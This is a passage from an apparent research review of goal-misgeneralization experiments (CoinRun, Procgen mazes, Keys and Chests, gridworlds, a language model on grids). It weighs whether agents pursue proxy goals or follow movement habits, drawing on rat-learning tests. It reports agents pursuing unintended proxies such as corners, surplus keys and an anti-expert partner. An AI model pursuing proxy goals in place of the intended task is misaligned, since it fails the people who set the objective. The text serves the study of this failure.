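This test is strong evidence against a lasting goal of being at the wall, but weaker evidence against the agent using the wall as a cue on the way. Every successful training episode ended at the coin beside the wall, so the agent never received feedback on what to do afterward. It could have learned to approach a tall wall on its right whenever one is visible, and to run right otherwise. Such an agent would also go through the wall and carry on.

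Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy pursues "move right" rather than "move to the wall". The runs support this if "move right" covers both a goal of being as far right as possible and a rule for moving right. An agent with the goal should go through a permeable wall because the space beyond it is farther right, and an agent with the rule should go through because it keeps taking the same action. Making the wall permeable therefore shows that the wall wasn't the target, but it doesn't show whether the agent has a target beyond it.

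### What the critic's estimates add

In a typical run that Langosco and colleagues plotted, the critic's estimate of future reward was highest around step 35, when the character was just to the left of the permeable wall, where the coin usually lay in training. The policy still moved the character past this point.

They also compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic had apparently learned to predict reward from the end of the level rather than from the coin.

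They also calculated how sensitive the estimate was to each pixel, and found it at least as sensitive to the end wall as to the coin. They treat this result cautiously because the method sometimes suggested that a deadly saw increased the estimate. They therefore considered only how strongly each part of the picture affected the estimate, and they allow that the coin might still have some influence.

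None of these estimates shows what goal the policy has. A critic learns to predict reward from the runs that the policy produces. In training, a character just in front of the end wall was about to touch the coin, whether it got there by seeking the wall, seeking the coin or running right. With any of these three policies, the critic would learn to assign a high value to the end of the level.

Discounting multiplies a reward's value by 0.999 for each step of delay, so a coin that the character is certain to reach in 35 steps is worth about 9.66 points now, compared with 10 for a coin it is about to touch. If a correct critic's estimate rises by much more than this difference of about 0.34 points during such a run, the rest of the rise must come from the decreasing risk of dying or getting stuck before the coin. A high estimate at the end therefore mostly means that the character has survived.

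The wall experiment shows that the critic can be a poor guide to the policy's behavior. Both are outputs of one network and share its image-processing layers, yet they respond differently to the same scene. Langosco and colleagues call what the policy learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". In their view, the critic learned to value the wall instead of the coin, and the policy then learned to move right instead of going to the wall. But the policy also collected real coins in training, so it may not have learned only from the critic's mistake. Neither was trained on what lies beyond the wall, so their disagreement there isn't surprising.

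### Does the way to the end ever lead left?

The goal of getting as far right as possible and the rule of running right require different actions when the character has to go left first, for example to get out from under a ledge. If the training levels contained such places, an agent that completed those levels must have learned more than a simple rightward rule. Without such places in training, the agent had no reason to learn to turn back, and it might fail a test that requires this even if it had a destination.

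*Procgen Benchmark*, the documentation that comes with the game's code, mentions no routes that double back. OpenAI's *The generalization challenge* describes a variant called CoinRun-Platforms, in which agents occasionally have to retrace their steps. This suggests that standard levels don't normally require turning back, though some might.

The blind policy of Armstrong and colleagues, which never presses left, provides some more direct evidence. It still got the coin in 55.50% of levels, so more than half of the levels let a character reach the coin without pressing left. Its failures don't show that the other levels require pressing left, since a policy that can't see will often run into a monster or fall into a chasm. Checking the code that generates the levels could settle the question. Even if the layout never forces the character left, a short step back could still help it dodge an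 enemy.

The agent usually sees only part of the level, which also limits what a test can show. The game has a setting that shows the whole level, but those images would be unfamiliar to an agent trained on the default view.

When the end of the level is off the screen, an agent without memory cannot see it and can only have learned that it is usually to the right. For most of the level, an agent that seeks the end can therefore do so only through smaller choices about how to get past the visible obstacles. A fair detour test, such as a route that goes left and then over a ledge, would have to fit on the screen.

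### The missing tests

None of the three papers reports a detour test in which the character has to go left to reach the end. Without one, we can't tell whether the agent seeks the end of the level or follows a rule to move right. Ordinary obstacles don't settle the question, because a movement rule can include a jump for each familiar obstacle. New levels from the usual generator don't settle it either, because the route to the end still runs generally to the right.

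The papers also don't report what happens when the character starts somewhere else. Starting it halfway along a normal level would reveal little, because the end would still be to the right. A useful test would start the character to the right of the end, with the end on the screen to make the test fair. For instance, the researchers could have started it beyond the permeable wall to see whether it ever went back. The existing runs partly show what an agent without memory would do, because the character did reach the far side of the wall and kept moving right. They don't show what the agents with memory that Shah and colleagues trained would do, because those agents weren't part of the wall experiment.

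A displacement test would also be informative for those agents. Procgen can save and restore the complete state of a game, so it is easy to repeat a run from the same moment. The papers report no such test for CoinRun, and Langosco and colleagues calculated their score for telling agents from devices only in a gridworld.

A detour test would also need a capability control to show that a similar network can go left when it has a reason to. The ACE agent comes closest to providing one, because it turns around and gets a coin it has passed in the same situation where the ordinary agent keeps jumping against the right wall. But the ACE agent had extra training on levels with moved coins, and it received the last two images and a record of its actions, which could help it judge its own movement. It was also moving toward a visible coin. An agent looking for a way around a ledge would have to move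 away from the end of the level before getting closer, and these experiments don't show that a comparable network can do that.

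## Do maze agents pursue the top-right corner?

Procgen mazes have routes that double back, which CoinRun levels seem to lack. In a large maze, the only route to the top-right corner often runs left or down for part of the way. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese out of the corner, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They class this as a location proxy and what the CoinRun policy learned as a directional proxy.

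The idea that the maze agents pursue the top-right corner is a hypothesis. Langosco and colleagues say that other objectives might also explain their agents' behavior, and that showing a plausible proxy is enough for their purposes. They report no test of the corner goal like the permeable-wall test in CoinRun.

### A growing region for the cheese

Across a series of networks, the researchers increased the top-right region that could hold the cheese during training from size 1 to size 16. The larger the region, the better the mouse did on mazes with the cheese anywhere. The researchers were surprised, though, that the mouse kept using the corner as a proxy after it had stopped being a perfect guide to the cheese, until the region was quite large.

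In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the equivalent failure. The difference may arise because a random coin could be anywhere in the level, whereas in a large maze with a five-by-five cheese region, the routes to the cheese and the corner are the same until the mouse is nearly there. Peli Grietzer and Alexander Turner note in a post about one of these networks that the decision square, where the two routes split, was almost always inside that region during training. Training therefore penalized the mouse for ignoring the cheese near the end of the route, but hardly ever for setting off toward the corner.

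In the smallest mazes, which are 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 squares, a five-by-five region covers the whole maze, so the cheese could also be on the left or at the bottom. But the cheese in these mazes is always close to the mouse, so the mouse could have learned to approach cheese only when it is close.

The score in this series counts only whether the mouse reached the cheese, so it doesn't show where the mouse went when it missed. Mini and colleagues report that the networks trained with regions of size 1 and 2 never pursued cheese outside the top-right five-by-five squares. Turner reports that even the network trained with the largest region, 15-by-15, sometimes goes to the corner, although in many of its training mazes the cheese could be anywhere.

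### How far would a compass rule get?

In the smallest mazes, which are 3 by 3, an agent following the compass rule reaches the top right in three of the four possible layouts. These mazes always have open corners and a wall in the center, and exactly one of the four squares between the corners is blocked. The rule fails only when the blocked square is directly above the bottom-right corner, where the agent gets stuck.

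In the largest mazes, it should nearly always fail. A 25-by-25 maze has 169 squares that are always open, in a 13-by-13 pattern, and the generator opens 168 of the 312 connections between neighbors. The other 46% stay closed. If the connections were independent, the ways right and up would both be closed at about 21% of these squares. The rule has to get past at least 11 of them after the start before it meets the top or right edge of the maze, and the chance of that is

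$$(1 - 0.21)^{11} \approx 0.07.$$

A policy using the bare compass rule can still get stuck along the edge. This estimate is rough because the connections aren't really independent, but a policy that reliably solves large mazes can't be using that rule.

The trained networks solve the mazes. According to Turner, training continued until they got the cheese in nearly every episode. Because they have no memory, they can't explore a branch and come back if it is a dead end. The correct branch at a fork may depend on a wall many squares away, so the network's action has to depend on distant parts of the maze.

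This is stronger evidence than anything from CoinRun, but it comes from mazes with cheese at or near the corner. A network could solve these mazes by finding a path to visible cheese, and simply tend to go right and up when the cheese is missing or too far away. The informative cases are squares in cheese-free mazes where the only route to the corner begins with a step left or down, which the compass rule never takes.

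Neither Langosco and colleagues nor Mini and colleagues report how often the mouse takes such left and down steps, or how often a compass rule would reach the corner in the same mazes. Mini and colleagues could have found out, since they calculated the policy's action probabilities on every free square. Their example plots show the policy heading along a path toward the top right when the mouse isn't near the cheese. But they made these plots to show the effects of changing the network's internal activity, and they didn't count the left and down steps.

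The plots also show that the mouse doesn't always reach the corner. In one example, it settles toward the bottom right. A mouse that was mainly trying to go right could end up there. It's less likely that the network can't navigate that kind of maze, because it nearly always succeeded in training, though there it had the cheese as a guide. It would help to know whether the squares where the mouse settles have walls to the right and above, as they would under the compass rule, and whether the same mouse continues to the corner when the cheese is there.

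### Cheese or corner?

Mini and colleagues asked when the network trained with a five-by-five region goes to the cheese and when it doesn't. They ran it once in each of 10,000 random mazes, then discarded the mazes without a decision square and those with cheese in the top-right five-by-five squares, which left 5,239.

This network is a standard example of goal misgeneralization, but the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, or about 3,740 mazes. Peli and Alex describe this base rate only as the accuracy of guessing always or never cheese, but Mini and colleagues specify that it comes from always predicting "reaches cheese". The mouse went to the corner instead in fewer than 28.6% of the runs, because in some mazes it reached neither.

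The researchers predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of maze features into a probability. They fitted it on 80% of the mazes and tested it on the rest, repeating this with different random splits. Using three distances together, its predictions were 82.4% accurate. The table shows how well it predicts with each distance alone and with only the other two.

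| Distance | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, in a straight line | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 75.4% | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | 76.1% | 81.7% |

The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as each of the three distances increased. The most useful of these was the distance between the cheese and the corner. The mouse was more likely to reach cheese near the corner, even though in all these mazes it had to leave the route to the corner to get the cheese.

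The corner of the maze seems to matter, rather than a position in the picture. The two differ in smaller mazes, which have padding around them. The cheese's distance from the bottom-left corner of the full 25-by-25 grid predicted the outcome no better than the base rate, at 71.3%. That distance is only a crude measure of position in the picture, but the result suggests that the network locates the cheese relative to the maze, much as Hamilton's rats searched relative to the pool wall instead of the room.

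Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context. Their case depends on which kind of distance matters. Accurate predictions alone don't show context-dependent goals, because an agent with fixed values for the cheese and the corner would also be predictable from distances.

### Steps or straight lines?

Consider an agent that assigns a fixed value $V_c$ to the cheese and $V_k$ to the corner, and discounts both by a factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. At a decision square $d_c$ steps from the cheese and $d_k$ steps from the corner, it chooses the cheese if

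$$V_c\,\gamma^{d_c} > V_k\,\gamma^{d_k}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad d_c - d_k < \frac{\ln(V_c/V_k)}{-\ln\gamma}.$$

This condition doesn't include straight-line distance. Suppose the cheese is six steps away in two mazes. In the first, the corridor to it is straight. In the second, the corridor goes up two squares, right two and down two, so the cheese is only two squares away in a straight line. If the corner is equally far in both mazes, the agent should make the same choice. If a network goes for the cheese more often in the second maze, the cheese's visual closeness must be having an effect.

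By the same formula, distance should matter little at the training discount factor of 0.999. An agent that valued the cheese 10% more than the corner would choose it unless it was at least 95 steps farther away. To switch between the two as often as this network does, an agent would have to value both almost equally or discount much more steeply. The network may not use the discount factor it was trained with, so this doesn't rule out a discounting agent.

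Peli and Alex argue that an effect of straight-line distance would rule out simple utility functions of this kind. They favor shard theory's description, in which training produces many separate influences on behavior, or "shards", each more active in situations like those where it led to reward. In training, the mouse got cheese that was close to both it and the corner, so each kind of closeness would now strengthen its tendency to approach the cheese. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* starts from a related hypothesis, that the cheese significantly affects the policy's decisions only within a certain area around it.

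### How strong is the straight-line effect?

The number of steps from the decision square to the cheese and the straight-line distance between them have a correlation of 0.886, so their effects are hard to separate. This correlation roughly doubles the standard errors of their coefficients. Leaving out the straight-line distance reduces accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, or about 37 of the 5,239 mazes.

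In a second batch of 10,000 runs, Peli and Alex found no loss of accuracy when they left out visual closeness to the cheese. They call this their biggest source of doubt, especially as their other results held up. They describe their evidence for the effect of visual closeness as weak and their statistical method as not fully rigorous. Mini and colleagues are more confident in their main text, where they say that visual closeness to the cheese activates the network's pursuit of it, but they are more cautious in their appendix.

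Results from other networks in the series give mixed support. Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on 13 networks, with about 550 mazes each. In all 13, the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when it was more steps away or when the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner was greater. The coefficient for straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese was negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in one.

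Editing mazes by hand provides better evidence than correlations because it can change one distance at a time. Peli and Alex found that adding steps between the decision square and the cheese, while keeping all straight-line distances the same, reliably made the mouse less likely to turn toward the cheese. They looked only at the first move, so the extra chances to make a mistake on a longer route couldn't explain the result. Edits that change only the straight-line distance to the cheese are harder to make, and their limited tests of these gave mixed results.

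The straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner is a better reason to doubt the simple discounting agent. It has a much larger effect on accuracy, and changing it by hand also changes how often the mouse gets the cheese. Once the step distances are known, this distance should not affect the choices of an agent with fixed values.

### Does the distance to the corner matter?

The number of steps from the cheese to the corner may be more informative about whether the corner is a goal, though Peli and Alex set this variable aside. When they added it to the three distances, accuracy rose to 84.1%, and its coefficient was positive, at about 1.1. They chose not to interpret it because its coefficient was negative when it was used alone.

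In a maze without loops, however, the route from cheese to corner passes through the decision square, so its length is $d_c + d_k$. The regression holds $d_c$ constant, so a longer route can only mean that the corner is farther from the decision square. The positive coefficient therefore means that the mouse gets the cheese more often when the corner is farther away, as the discounting agent would. The change of sign is also unsurprising, because the total alone mixes two distances that should have opposite effects.

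This is some evidence that the walking distance to the corner affects the mouse's choice, which a compass rule alone couldn't explain, but it's far from conclusive. The variables are still strongly correlated, and the number of steps to the corner predicted nothing on its own. The regression also used the result of the whole run rather than the first move, so a longer route to the corner gives the mouse more opportunities to turn back and find the cheese by chance. Editing mazes to lengthen only the route from the decision square to the corner would avoid these problems.

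### One utility function or several tendencies?

Peli and Alex acknowledge that a simple but clever utility function might still explain their two strongest effects. In their example, an agent gains value every turn, and gains more the closer it is to the top right. Reaching the cheese adds a fixed amount, and the agent discounts the future but doesn't know that the cheese ends the episode. Such an agent would detour for cheese near the corner, because it loses little by staying in that area, and would prefer short detours to long ones. They doubt that this would fit the data in detail but say it deserves a fair test. If it did fit, the network would be acting as if it valued being near a particular place, which is close to a location goal.

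Peli and Alex also suspect that the network's priorities change as the mouse moves, which decision squares alone can't show. The discounting agent never turns back after turning toward the cheese, since every step brings the cheese closer and takes the corner farther away. If straight-line distance matters, a mouse might turn back when a winding corridor leads it visually away from the cheese. Arrows that point toward the cheese at the decision square but away from it farther along the same corridor would be evidence of this. Peli and Alex recommend the arrow plots for checking consistency but don't report how often such reversals occur.

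Neither description settles whether the mouse pursues the corner or follows a movement rule. The rule "approach cheese that looks close, otherwise head up and right" is also a set of context-dependent tendencies, and it could produce much of the same pattern at decision squares. Mini and colleagues speak of several goals, and the evidence that the cheese is one of them is fairly good, because moving the cheese changes where the mouse goes. These statistics include no equivalent test for the corner, because the corner never moves relative to the maze.

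### Is the network too weak to be informative?

A commenter on the post objected that this network is too weak to reveal much about how smarter agents make decisions, and expected stronger ones to seek the cheese more consistently, perhaps by learning an explicit pathfinding algorithm. Turner replied that the network was already strong enough for its task. A version with a quarter as many channels per layer also learned to get the cheese every time, and networks that Mini retrained with the same design behaved similarly. He thought explicit search was basically ruled out without substantial design changes, because networks of this type represent it awkwardly.

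A second reader was more suspicious of the simple training task than of the network's size. High training scores don't resolve this objection, because going toward the corner first almost always worked in training.

The first reader proposed repeating the experiment with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment along with a policy, and offered an even bet that a medium-sized or larger version would get the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes. Turner said that result would somewhat surprise him. Neither reported running the experiment. Such a result would show that a different system learns something else from the same mazes, but not that the original network had a single goal.

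The reader also suggested training a mouse with cheese in both the top-right and bottom-right corners, and predicted that it would nearly always find the cheese in tests. Turner was unsure what the mouse would do when it missed. He thought it might have learned to go to those two corners or to go right in general, and he leaned toward the second.

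## Which tests did the other toy studies run?

The end of a CoinRun level is always to the right, and the corner of the Procgen maze is always up and to the right, so in both games a fixed movement habit can look like pursuit of a goal. In several other demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, the thing the policy seems to pursue can be anywhere, so a habit of moving in one direction would seldom reach it.

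### Color or shape?

Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in a random place in each Procgen maze. Each test maze had a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead, again in random places, so the mouse had to choose between the old color and the old shape. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs.

This count leaves out mazes where the mouse had to pass through the line to get to the gem. The opposite case also matters, because when the gem lies on the way to the line, even a mouse that wants the line reaches the gem first. Langosco and colleagues don't mention leaving out those mazes. If they made up a share $f$ of the total, a mouse with no preference would go to the gem in

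$$f + \frac{1-f}{2}$$

of its runs. For this to equal 89%, $f$ would have to be 78%, which is implausibly high for two random squares in a maze. So the preference for yellow is real, though 89% may overstate it.

The result rules out a location goal and any simple movement rule, because the gem had no usual place or direction. The mouse is also unlikely to be just moving straight toward the gem, since it would then get stuck in dead ends. The policy must be using the layout of the maze to reach something yellow. But the experiment didn't test other starting positions, because the usual maze generator always puts the mouse at the bottom left.

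Brown and Young trained 108 maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, then gave each agent 276 pairs of objects to choose between. Shape usually influenced the choice more than color did. Image size may explain why this differs from the Procgen result. Procgen fits mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares into 64 by 64 pixels, so a gem or a line in the largest mazes is less than three pixels wide. Brown and Young showed 8-by-8 mazes at 128 by 128 pixels, so an object could be up to 16 pixels wide and its shape was much easier to see.

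They also checked whether each agent's choices were consistent. They gave every object a single score and assumed that the chance of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest. An agent that ignored the objects and followed a fixed route wouldn't rank them this consistently, unless the mazes systematically put some objects in easier places. An agent could still choose differently from one maze to another, since each prediction concerns 100 runs and effects of distance like those in the corner network could average out.

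Most of these agents learned to reach one object and then trained on a second. They still favored features of the first object, even those the second didn't share. An agent's latest reward therefore doesn't fully predict what it will approach, much as a rat's latest habit didn't fully show what it had learned about the maze.

### Keys and shields that have lost their use

In Keys and Chests, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests in a maze. Each chest uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test mazes the ratio was reversed, and half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest.

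At the training discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 50 steps reduces the value of the last chest by only about 5%, so even an agent that pursued only chests could make some wasted trips with little loss. But the game displays the keys that the agent is carrying in the top right corner of the picture, and this agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those while chests were still unopened, which an agent that pursued only chests wouldn't do.

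Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests. A habit of approaching any key in the picture would produce the same behavior. The agent's trips toward the display of keys it already has fit the habit somewhat better, because those keys can't add to its collection. But the agent might also have the goal and mistake the display for more keys. It probably rarely held so many unused keys in training, where chests were plentiful.

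If an agent keeps collecting keys after they become useless, that is evidence that it isn't pursuing the intended goal, but it doesn't separate a proxy goal from a habit. The test resembles the one psychologists use for habits in their other sense, behavior that continues after its reward has lost its value. By that standard, an agent that keeps collecting surplus keys has a habit, but an agent whose proxy goal is to collect keys would do the same, because it values a surplus key as much as any other.

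The same limitation applies to the Monster Gridworld of Shah and colleagues. On a 14-by-14 grid, the agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. If the agent is carrying a shield, the collision destroys the monster and uses up the shield instead. Some agents trained on runs of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present. In tests of 200 steps, the agents often destroyed all the monsters early, which made further shields useless.

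The agents trained on short runs collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step runs. Shah and colleagues place these short-run agents in the middle of a spectrum, between always preferring shields and preferring them only when there are monsters. Agents trained on 100-step runs, which had therefore seen grids without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step runs. This test varied only run length, so it can't show whether the agents pursue shields as a goal or just step onto any shield nearby. An agent can carry at most ten shields, so one way to find out would be to fill its inventory and see whether it still walks to an eleventh.

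In their Tree Gridworld, the agent never stops learning. It earns a point for each tree it chops, and new trees appear faster when more are standing. With the published settings, a new tree takes about 12 steps on average to appear when one is left, and about a million when none are. The agent learned to chop well and soon cleared nearly all the trees. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to leave some standing.

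Shah and colleagues measured this change by giving the policy different numbers of trees and scoring how readily it chopped, from 0 for a random policy to 1 for a greedy one. Before the collapse, the policy still chopped when only one to three trees were left. By the end, it mostly left the trees alone unless there were at least seven. A policy that aims for a lasting supply would do this, but so would one with a fixed rule to chop only at seven or more. The scores show that the policy responds to the number of trees, but they don't show whether it takes the consequences of chopping into account.

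### Following the wrong partner

Another agent had to visit five colored spheres in an order that changed from run to run, in a three-dimensional world with obstacles. In training it often had an expert partner that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow the partner. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", which always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it anyway and scored far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe its past reward.

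No fixed direction or location can explain this, because the correct order, the obstacles and the partner's route all varied. The agent also wasn't pursuing the rewarded spheres, or at least not in a way that responded to the penalties. Its goal may have been to visit the spheres its partner visited, or it may just have moved toward the partner. The agent was also trained, as a separate task, to predict the partner's relative position, which could have made the partner an especially strong cue.

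These two explanations predict different behavior once the partner is gone. In training, the partner sometimes disappeared partway through a run, and the agent continued from memory in the order it had seen, so it can do more than follow a moving object. But the partner never disappeared in the tests with the anti-expert. If it had, an agent that treats the partner's route as a guide to the right spheres should have continued in the wrong order, while one that only follows a visible partner would have had nothing to follow.

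Shah and colleagues also apply the idea to language models. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2 after ten worked examples with two unknown variables each, Gopher asked what 6 was. The researchers describe its misgeneralized goal as asking questions before computing the answer. A habit of asking questions would explain the response equally well, and their definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't require them to choose between the two explanations.

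### Random starts in the minimax-regret study

Abdel Sadek and colleagues set out to prevent goal misgeneralization, but their experiments also come closer than the Procgen studies to testing a corner goal from different starts. They built three environments on a 13-by-13 grid where each square has a 25% chance of being a wall:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is in the top-left corner in most training levels and can be anywhere in the test levels.
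- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish share a square in most training levels and have separate random places in the test levels.
- Their version of Keys and Chests has three keys and ten chests in most training levels, and the reverse in the test levels.

They scored the policies in two ways. The mouse earned a point on the intended score for reaching the cheese. It earned a point on the proxy score, which they never used in training, for reaching the corner for the first time or for reaching the dish. For Keys and Chests, where a proxy score is hard to define, they recorded how many keys the mouse carried on average. The two scores together show where the mouse goes when it misses the cheese.

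The standard training method draws levels from a fixed mixture. The alternatives favor levels with high regret, the gap between the reward a policy gets in a level and the most that any policy could get. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods train it on such levels more often. One of them, prioritized level replay, can only repeat levels it has already encountered. Another, ACCEL, also edits them slightly.

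With standard training, the mouse misgeneralized in Cheese in the Corner until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese in a random place, whereas 2% had made a large difference in CoinRun. With every regret-based method, 1% was enough to prevent the failure in Cheese in the Corner. The strongest version of ACCEL, which received the best possible score for each level from a separate program, prevented the failure in all three environments even when only one training level in 100,000 separated the two goals. But when ACCEL had to estimate the best score from past runs, it did worse than standard training in Keys and Chests.

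As intended scores fell, proxy scores rose, so policies with low intended scores were still reaching the corner, the dish or surplus keys. For the corner, this is some evidence of equifinality, because the mouse started on a random square in each level. It is also partial evidence about displacement, because the networks have no memory.

A version of the compass rule for this environment would go left if that square is free and otherwise up. With $i$ columns and $j$ rows still to go, its chance of reaching the corner is

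$$p(i,j) = \tfrac{3}{4}\,p(i-1,j) + \tfrac{3}{16}\,p(i,j-1).$$

The first term covers cases where the square to the left is free, and the second covers cases where it is a wall but the square above is free. Once the mouse reaches the left or top edge, it has only one possible move, and each further step succeeds with probability 3/4. Averaged over all starts, a mouse following the rule reaches the corner about 19% of the time in the test levels. No policy could exceed 75%, because the corner is a wall in a quarter of those levels. In training levels with the cheese in the corner, the rule would succeed about 25% of the time.

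Abdel Sadek and colleagues report high scores on levels of both kinds, so the bare rule is a poor explanation. But a slightly better rule that also sidesteps single obstacles might do well without finding a whole route, because scattered walls leave much of the grid open and seldom form deep dead ends. These levels therefore test varied starts better than Procgen mazes do, but they test route-finding less.

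The main experiments don't include a detour test, although the study had most of what one needs. The random grids contain loops, ACCEL adds and removes walls and moves the mouse's starting square when it edits levels, and a program computes shortest paths to the cheese. But the study used the edits only to produce training levels and didn't compare the mouse's path before and after an edit. One comparison kept the walls and the start the same across 122 levels and moved the cheese. Policies with better training, or with more exceptions in their training levels, reached the cheese at a larger share of its positions.

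### A language model on a grid

Arghal and colleagues ran a fuller set of tests, but on GPT-OSS-20B, a language model with about 20 billion parameters. The model received each grid as text, was told to reach a marked goal, and chose one move at a time. A small policy is very different because it has to learn what to approach from reward alone.

Reflecting, rotating or transposing the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference across 300 grids with ten runs on each. The swap reverses every direction along the route, so a model that preferred to go right should have done better on one version than on the other in many of the grids. None of the small-policy studies checks for a preferred direction as directly.

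The model was less successful at ignoring useless objects. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward it. If those moves had been random, roughly half would have brought it closer to the key. However, only about 28 of every 1,000 moves were non-optimal, and about 21 of those went toward the key.

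Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of the games described in its training text. The agents in Keys and Chests instead approached keys because keys had helped them earn reward. In both cases, an object that was useful in training still attracted the agent when the object had no use.

They also examined whether the model's mistakes came from misunderstanding the grid. They trained a classifier to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that some failures came from a faulty picture of the grid rather than from the lack of a goal, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because often one or two of the four possible moves are good, so a random move would be right 25% to 50% of the time.

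### The tests side by side

The table adds a fifth test, retargeting, to the four from rat experiments. Retargeting is any change that moves or replaces what the policy seems to pursue, to see whether the policy follows. "Partly run" means the levels varied in the relevant way but nobody scored the test separately, or the test covered only part of the question. "Not run" means the study's main experiments didn't include the test.

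| Environment | Different starts | Displacement | Detour | New layouts | Retargeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun (end of the level) | not run | not run | not run | partly run | not run |
| Procgen maze (corner) | partly run | partly run | not run | partly run | partly run |
| Color-against-shape maze | not run | not run | not run | partly run | run |
| Mazes with pairs of objects | not run | not run | not run | partly run | run |
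| Keys and Chests, Procgen version | not run | not run | not run | partly run | partly run |
| Monster Gridworld | not run | not run | not run | not run | partly run |
| Tree Gridworld | not run | not run | not run | not run | partly run |
| Partner-following agent | not run | not run | not run | partly run | run |
| Cheese in the Corner | partly run | partly run | not run | partly run | not run |
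| Cheese on a Dish | partly run | partly run | not run | partly run | run |
| Keys and Chests, random walls | partly run | partly run | not run | partly run | partly run |
| Language model on a grid | partly run | not run | not run | run | run |

For the Procgen corner, the entries for starts and displacement come from the action probabilities that Mini and colleagues recorded on every square. The last entry comes from their edits to the network's internal activity.

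None of these studies ran a detour test, although others outside the table may have. The evidence against a movement rule is best for policies whose apparent target moved (the gem, the dish, the partner and the goal in the language model's grid). The end of the CoinRun level and the corner of the maze stayed where they were, and a movement rule is the most serious competing explanation in those two cases. When a target can't move, the experimenter has to change the start or the route instead. The CoinRun and corner studies did little to vary the start and didn't change the route.

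## Can the policy be redirected to a new target?

Retargetability is how far an experimenter can redirect a network's behavior to a new target by changing only what specifies the target. Sometimes the experimenter can move the target in the world, as Langosco and colleagues did with the gem. If the target can't be moved, as with the top-right corner, it may still be possible to change only the internal state that stands for it.

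Psychologists have long made such internal changes in animals. Their method makes the old target unattractive rather than giving the animal a new one.

### Making the food unwanted

In an outcome devaluation test, an animal first learns to do something for food, such as pressing a lever. The experimenter then makes the food unwanted, usually away from the apparatus, and finally lets the animal press the lever again without giving it any food. The apparatus looks the same as before, so if the animal now presses less, its behavior must depend on how much it values the food it expects. The experimenter has to withhold the food because, if pressing still produced it, the animal could learn during the test that pressing has bad results, and even a pure habit would fade.

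Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. They then taught half the rats to avoid the food they had earned and the other half to avoid the free food. In the test, the rats that had learned to avoid the earned food pressed less than the others. Since both groups had learned an aversion, a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The result held whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or alternately within each session.

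More training can change the outcome. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) summarizes animal research in which moderately trained rats work less for a devalued food, while extensively trained rats keep pressing out of habit. This resembles the shift from places to turns in the cross-maze, but *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* notes that researchers have not always replicated the effect of overtraining in animals.

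A rat may also keep pressing because it hasn't yet found out that it dislikes the food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar water, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. An injection of lithium chloride, which causes illness, followed either immediately or six hours later. When tested without sugar water the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, all the rats were injected immediately, and half tasted the sugar water again before the test. Those rats also performed the first action less often.

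If the experimenters had measured only the first action and skipped the extra taste, they might have concluded that the rats were acting out of habit. The test therefore needs its own capability control to show that the animal has registered the change in value.

The same problem affects a dispute about humans. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat one snack until they no longer wanted it. People with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterward, while people with three days of training kept pressing. De Wit and colleagues failed to produce habits through extra training in five experiments, two of which closely followed Tricomi's. In another, participants pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group had six training trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes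 on one wrist, but the extra training didn't make participants more likely to keep pressing that wrist's pedal.

Two later replications of Tricomi's experiment also found that extra training had no effect. In both, many participants kept pressing for the devalued snack even after one day of training, and the researchers suggested that the task creates habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many participants still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They repeated the experiment with 107 students, using money instead of food, and devalued one of the two rewards by turning it into a loss. Three days of training again had no more effect than one, but most participants stopped working for the devalued outcome. The devaluation tended to have worked less well for those who continued. Vázquez-Millán's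 team found the same relationship when they reanalyzed the data from the two replications.

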